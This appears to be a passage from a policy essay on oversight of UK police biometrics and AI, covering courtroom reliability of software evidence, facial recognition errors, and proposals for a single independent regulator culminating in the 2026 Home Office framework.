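That claim should be tested separately, and researchers could do so by comparing what offenders disclose with and without a polygraph. But a positive result would not show that the polygraph can detect lies. If people talk because they believe the machine can catch them out, a convincing dummy might work just as well, and the benefit would depend on keeping them misinformed. There is also a risk that a supervisor who sees a "deceptive" result will treat it as a finding. The committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee, observed that reliability is only part of the matter, particularly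 with polygraphs, and that one must also ask what question the technology is supposed to answer.

The same shift can easily happen with police AI. A force can buy a tool to identify suspects and then, when someone questions its accuracy, say that it only generates leads. That may be a good use, but the force then needs evidence that the leads are worth following.

### Arguing from the solved case

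McCartney warned that catching one murderer can be used to justify a whole technology, an argument she has also developed with the social scientist Matthias Wienroth. She based the warning partly on newer uses of DNA and gave the peers two examples: forensic phenotyping, which predicts a person's appearance from their DNA, and forensic genealogy, which traces offenders through their relatives' family trees.

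A solved murder shows that a technology can work at least once, and for a very serious crime once may count for a lot. Working out how often it helps would also require knowing how many times investigators tried it, how often it pointed to the wrong person, and how many of the successes would have come anyway. People who want to keep a technology have every reason to remember its successes, and searches that lead nowhere seldom make the news.

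Thompson's detention shows that a false match can lead police to detain an innocent man, but not how often this happens. Sceptics who rely on his experience alone make the same mistake as a police force that relies on one arrest to make its case.

### Testing AI evidence in court

Courts in England and Wales currently presume that a computer was working properly. Until 1999, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the machine had been operating correctly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which expected the presumption to work fairly. The presumption then helped to convict sub-postmasters using records from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, because defendants had no access to the evidence that would have exposed the faults.

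*Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors include McCartney, proposes to reverse this. The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that software-generated evidence is reliable. That is demanding, since prosecutors ordinarily have to prove the case as a whole to that standard, not each piece of evidence, although the law already applies it to disputed confessions. Applying it to every till receipt would be unworkable, so the submission proposes three tiers of scrutiny, with the closest for complex probabilistic systems and the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

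They also say the defence should receive reports of known errors, maintenance and update records, transaction logs, and information on whether anyone could access the system remotely. A judge could examine this material at a reliability hearing before trial, supported by an independent audit. The update records matter because a validation study is of little help if the police force was running a different version when it used the tool.

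By April 2025 the authors knew of no UK case in which anyone had challenged the reliability of a police probabilistic system in court. They cited an Ohio case instead, in which police had used a facial recognition match to get a search warrant. The judge likened the match to an anonymous tip, ruled that it was not enough to justify the search, and excluded the alleged murder weapon that officers had found. That comparison seems about right for a system in which most alerts could be wrong.

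The PROBabLE Futures team then asked people from policing, law, psychology, linguistics and the AI industry to criticise its plans for two mock trials. In an account McCartney co-wrote, the team reports that it expected hard questions about algorithms but heard more about how officers gathered the evidence, what they disclosed, and whether the investigation was any good. Participants worried that a jury focused on the AI might not notice that the case was weak.

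The invited experts were more comfortable with automatic transcription, which anyone can check against the recording, than with software that looks for an object from a witness's description. They also thought a force using facial recognition should have its testing record ready by the time a case reaches trial. Finding a witness who can explain how the system produced a result may be harder, since an officer who presses a button and reads the result can't necessarily do so. These are the experts' opinions, and what they said about juries is a prediction.

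The appeal in *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, supports them on the human side of the problem. A police officer had given Microsoft Copilot a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the court's response as a stark warning. No accuracy test on Copilot would have prevented this, because the software did roughly what the officer asked. Paul and Lawal report a subtler version of the problem from the project's earlier workshop, where the computer scientist Muffy Calder warned that two officers who draft their statements with the same language model could sound so alike that the defence accuses them of collusion.

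The project has since held its first mock trial, to find out whether explanations that sound convincing in a research laboratory survive cross-examination. Two trials are too few to show how juries generally treat AI evidence, but they may well be enough to show which questions an expert witness can't answer.

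## The regulator proposed for police biometrics and AI

Courts see police software only when its output reaches a trial. All other tools have to be checked while the police are using them, and in June 2021 a committee of peers tried to find out who was responsible for doing this.

### Three answers from 2021

Baroness Hallett, a former judge who sat on the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, asked the witnesses what the inquiry should concentrate on. McCartney said it should concentrate on responsibility. Codes, frameworks and guidelines were already "spinning around all the time", she said, and policing had plenty of organisations, but she couldn't see which of them would decide what rules applied and then enforce them.

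When asked about monitoring, McCartney didn't want to add another organisation, so she first suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council could require every force to have independent monitoring and gather the results nationally. This would have been quick to arrange, since the council already existed. But the council coordinates chief constables and does not command them, so the plan depended on their agreement.

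Sylvie Delacroix proposed a more formal system, with national accreditation and a national register where suppliers would have to deposit every algorithm the justice system uses so that auditors could examine it regularly. She called it "a no-brainer" that the justice system should not use products from companies that refused.

Charles Raab was more concerned with what the law should cover. He preferred to regulate purposes and activities, such as predicting a particular kind of crime. He said that when technology moves quickly, people are tempted to write one law for computers and another for facial recognition, which he thought was the wrong approach. He accepted that it is hard to turn general law into something a police officer on the beat can follow.

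In March 2022 the committee went further than McCartney. Its report, *Technology Rules?*, called for a compulsory register of algorithms and a single national body set up by statute. The government refused to create the body, saying the police were already subject to a comprehensive set of checks and balances.

### Why the government changed course

Three years later, however, the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) described those same checks as a patchwork that is "fragmented and difficult to understand". It listed seven bodies with some part in overseeing facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which opened that December, gave the example of a Croydon resident who wants to understand why the police may scan faces on the local high street. That person would typically have to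 read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policies and impact assessments.

The Home Office wanted to protect the public, but it also wanted the police to use facial recognition at "significantly greater scale", and thought the existing law did not give forces the confidence to do so. A clear law can restrain the police and still lead to far more scanning if it removes the legal doubt that was holding them back.

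The consultation asked whether a new law should cover only the matching of faces, fingerprints and DNA, or also software that infers what a person is feeling or doing, such as pacing at a known suicide spot, and software that follows a jacket or a bag through hours of CCTV. It excluded secret surveillance because other legislation governs it.

### The scheme McCartney co-signed

In their February 2026 response, Oswald and colleagues took an approach close to Raab's. They argued that the law should define activities rather than list technologies, because a list would need revising almost as soon as it came into force. When the purpose is law enforcement, public safety or crime prevention, their definition covers almost anything an organisation might do with information about people's bodies or behaviour, as well as the automated tracking of their clothes and possessions. It includes covert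 work but excludes the intelligence agencies.

Any of these activities would be an offence unless the user met the legal conditions. This structure comes from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which makes certain kinds of surveillance criminal unless an agency follows the Act. The proposed scheme would be much tougher than the law on forensic science, where breaching the Code of Practice is not in itself an offence.

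An independent regulator would then sort activities by risk, considering how intrusive each one is and how serious the harm could be.

| Risk | Example | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | CCTV that switches on when it detects a person | Follow a code of practice and update a transparency register |
| Medium | Retrospective facial recognition | Do the same, notify the regulator of the use, and have evaluation results already registered |
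| High | Live facial recognition | Use a certified tool, based on science the regulator has approved, and get authorisation for the use |

Suppose a detective wants to use retrospective facial recognition to compare a CCTV still of a burglar with custody photographs. The force would already have evaluated the software, registered the results and told the regulator what it uses the software for. The detective would follow the code, including its rules on match thresholds and which photographs to search, but would not need permission for each search. That seems sensible, since police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database alone.

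If the software finds a match and the prosecution wants to put it before a jury, a search that began in the middle tier would move to the top one, because Oswald and colleagues class the use of biometric AI "in any evidential context" as high risk. This is a problem because a detective can't know at the outset which searches will end up in court. Oswald and colleagues allow for retrospective authorisation, which might solve this, but they don't say how it would work here. A force could also treat the match purely as a lead and prove the burglar's identity some other way.

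A match can do harm even when police treat it only as a lead. In a letter about the consultation, the Joint Committee on Human Rights cites a February 2026 news report that police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition error. The distance suggests that the error came from a search of stored images rather than a camera in the street. If so, the search would have counted as medium-risk under the submission's scheme and would have gone ahead without a regulator's prior approval.

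Live facial recognition would need three approvals. The regulator would first decide whether the science was valid, then test and certify the particular product. A police force would also need authorisation for how it intended to use the product. A force with a certified system could therefore still be refused permission to scan a shopping street for people who owe fines. Once the cameras were running, the regulator would inspect and audit the force. It could issue enforcement orders and, if necessary, prosecute.

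The authors expect polygraphs and emotion detection to fail at the first of these stages because the science behind them is unsound. For urgent cases, they would allow emergency use and "class" authorisations, which cover a type of case in advance. For example, police might have standing permission to search driving-licence photographs for a murder suspect when other means of identification have failed.

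This proposal is very different from McCartney's in 2021, when she asked the police chiefs to take the lead. The submission doesn't discuss her earlier view, and it has thirteen signatories, so it is unclear which parts are hers. It does not necessarily conflict with her worry about adding organisations, though. The signatories take no position on whether an existing regulator should do the job, and they suggest combining parts of the remits of three existing offices: the Forensic Science Regulator, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of DNA, fingerprints and public cameras.

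### Would it work?

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Evaluation can take up to 30% of a project's budget, so the authors propose pooling the testing nationally. Suppose ten forces each budget £200,000 for the same tool and spend 30% of that on evaluation, for a total of £600,000 on ten similar tests. A single national test might cost £150,000, and each force could then spend £20,000 checking the tool with its own cameras and staff, for a total of £350,000. The local checks are still needed because a national laboratory can't test the conditions in every force's area. The authors also suggest licensing academic laboratories to do evaluations, though as academics they have some stake in that proposal.

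Delay is a harder problem. If live facial recognition finds dangerous people, some of them will stay free while a force waits for a certificate. The Home Office credits the technology with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, for offences including rape and domestic abuse. An emergency procedure would help with a kidnapping but not with the routine arrests a force misses while it waits.

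The harm done by the delay depends on how many of those people officers would have caught anyway. Oswald and colleagues say arrest numbers should not be treated as a robust evaluation, and they want forces to consider what else the officers could have done, such as pursuing particular suspects for violence against women. Their point also applies to newer figures in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which reports 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon over about six months and a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the previous year. Without figures for similar places that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

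The regulator would also have to decide what to do when a supplier updates certified software. Oswald and colleagues call for continuing evaluation and want the regulator to review changes to match thresholds, but they don't say how much a product can change before it needs a new certificate. Forces will be stuck on old versions if every update needs one, but without any recertification the certificate will soon describe software that nobody is running. One compromise would be to test each new version on a fixed set of images and require full approval only when the error rates shift, though suppliers might then tune their products to the test.

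The criminal offence seems too broad as drafted. The authors want to include private organisations because supermarkets and tram operators now do things similar to what the police do, and it would be hard to justify holding only the police to high standards. But their example of a low-risk use is a camera that switches on when someone walks by. Read literally, the offence would cover a shopkeeper who installed one to deter thieves and forgot to update the register. A civil penalty would surely be enough for the low-risk tier. The authors accept that much of the scheme needs further scoping.

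The proposed scheme is stronger on tools that never produce evidence for a court. An activity-based law would apply to the scanning itself, whether or not a trial follows, so it would cover mistaken street stops, which the forensic Code of Practice largely misses.

It would still leave out much of police AI. The definition covers bodies, behaviour and belongings, so a map of likely burglary hot-spots or a program that sorts 101 calls would probably fall outside it. So would a general chatbot like the one in the *Gibson* case, when an officer uses it to draft a victim's statement. The government's plan is also limited to "biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies". Calling the proposed body an AI regulator therefore overstates what either plan would deliver.

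Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports live facial recognition partly because "a real police officer" makes the final decision. Oswald and colleagues cite the researchers Fussey and Murray, who found that when officers disagreed about a match, they most often resolved it by confirming the computer's answer. An officer who nearly always agrees with the software provides little protection against its errors. The submission therefore calls for the codes to cover how results appear on screen and how staff respond to them, because a rule that a human must be involved would not be enough.

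### One regulator instead of several

The government has responded to the complaint about adding another organisation by proposing to merge some existing ones. The Home Office expected the new body to absorb at least the Forensic Science Regulator and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. At its largest, it might resemble the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and authorise individual uses of the technology in advance, which is close to what the submission proposes for high-risk tools.

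In *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics*, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner supports exploring the merger. Scotland already has a statutory code, and people can complain to the commissioner if they think the police have broken it. The commissioner says this works "exceptionally well", though this is a self-assessment.

After a merger, a police force scanning faces would still answer to two regulators, the merged body and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The Office backs the plan but intends to keep its own role. It warned against duplicated responsibilities and conflicting requirements, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use*.

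Some critics doubt that a new framework is needed. Biometric Update's *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog* argues that Parliament already gave the police a framework for applying scientific methods, with a regulator and a code, when it passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to build a framework from scratch. But the Act was written for investigations and evidence, and extending it to every face a camera scans would change its purpose considerably.

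The Forensic Science Regulator, Marc Bailey, has not publicly taken a side on the proposal. In a December 2025 newsletter, he notes that the new body would probably build on his office's existing role, and encourages forensic practitioners, police and technology providers to respond (Forensic Science Regulator, 2025). The newsletter also shows that his office already has a lot to do. Police forces were supposed to have accreditation for examining crime scenes by April 2027, and Bailey was considering an extension with milestones. If a merged regulator also covers facial recognition, ministers and the press will probably care more about the cameras than about fingerprint bureaux. McCartney already fears that forensic science loses the competition for money, and after a merger it could have to compete for money within its own regulator too.

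### What the government has decided

The Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation closing in February, but it published its response on 4 November 2026, about six months late. It had received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails but, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), did not treat them as representative of the public.

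The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) commits the government to a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body will take over and expand the existing oversight roles, and will have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Ministers also plan a statutory code for the police, a separate one for businesses, and independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

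This gives McCartney and her co-authors much of what they asked for. The government has accepted that voluntary standards are not enough and that the regulator should be independent of the police. It has not adopted their proposal to make using the technology an offence unless the user meets the conditions, or promised that the regulator will approve high-risk uses beforehand. The strongest sanction it describes is a court injunction, which the Home Office reserves for "extreme cases". The Forensic Science Regulator can already seek injunctions, but reluctance to stop work that the police can't do without has been a problem.

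The rule on when the police may use live facial recognition also looks weak. The Home Office says its use must be proportionate and "intelligence led", and that officers should use it only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. In a city the size of London, wanted people could be almost anywhere. How much the rule limits the police will depend largely on whether the code requires evidence about particular people and places.

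Al Murray, director of PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, welcomed the framework and said that technology is most beneficial with strong safeguards and public accountability. Murray also called facial recognition one of several "proven capabilities". PoliceAI is responsible for testing tools for accuracy, so it matters whether the new regulator can overrule its results.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised that question, without naming PoliceAI, in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He supports the government's direction but asks who will decide whether each technology works and is acceptable, what powers of audit the new body will have, and whether it will have enough money and expertise. In 2021, McCartney wanted much the same things settled, but there is now at least a plan to make one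 body responsible.

Meanwhile, the police are expanding their use of the technology. The government has spent £11 million on tripling the number of live facial recognition vans, and forces will be able to use a new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027. In February, Oswald and colleagues had asked for reassurance that this expansion was not inevitable. Liberty (2026), the civil liberties group, welcomed the promise of a law in May but said the safeguards should have been in place before the police used the cameras on the high street. McCartney had told the peers much the same about new technologies in general.

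The Police Reform Bill, which will carry the new framework, had not reached Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. The forensic regulator's powers took effect more than two years after Parliament passed the 2021 Act. If the bill became law in mid-2027 and the delay was similar, the new body would get its powers in the second half of 2029. The Home Office wants the regime to run for at least three years before it considers a review, and it plans to measure success by how the public, the police and others react. It also intends to collect data on how forces use the technology, but it has not said it will count the people they wrongly stop.
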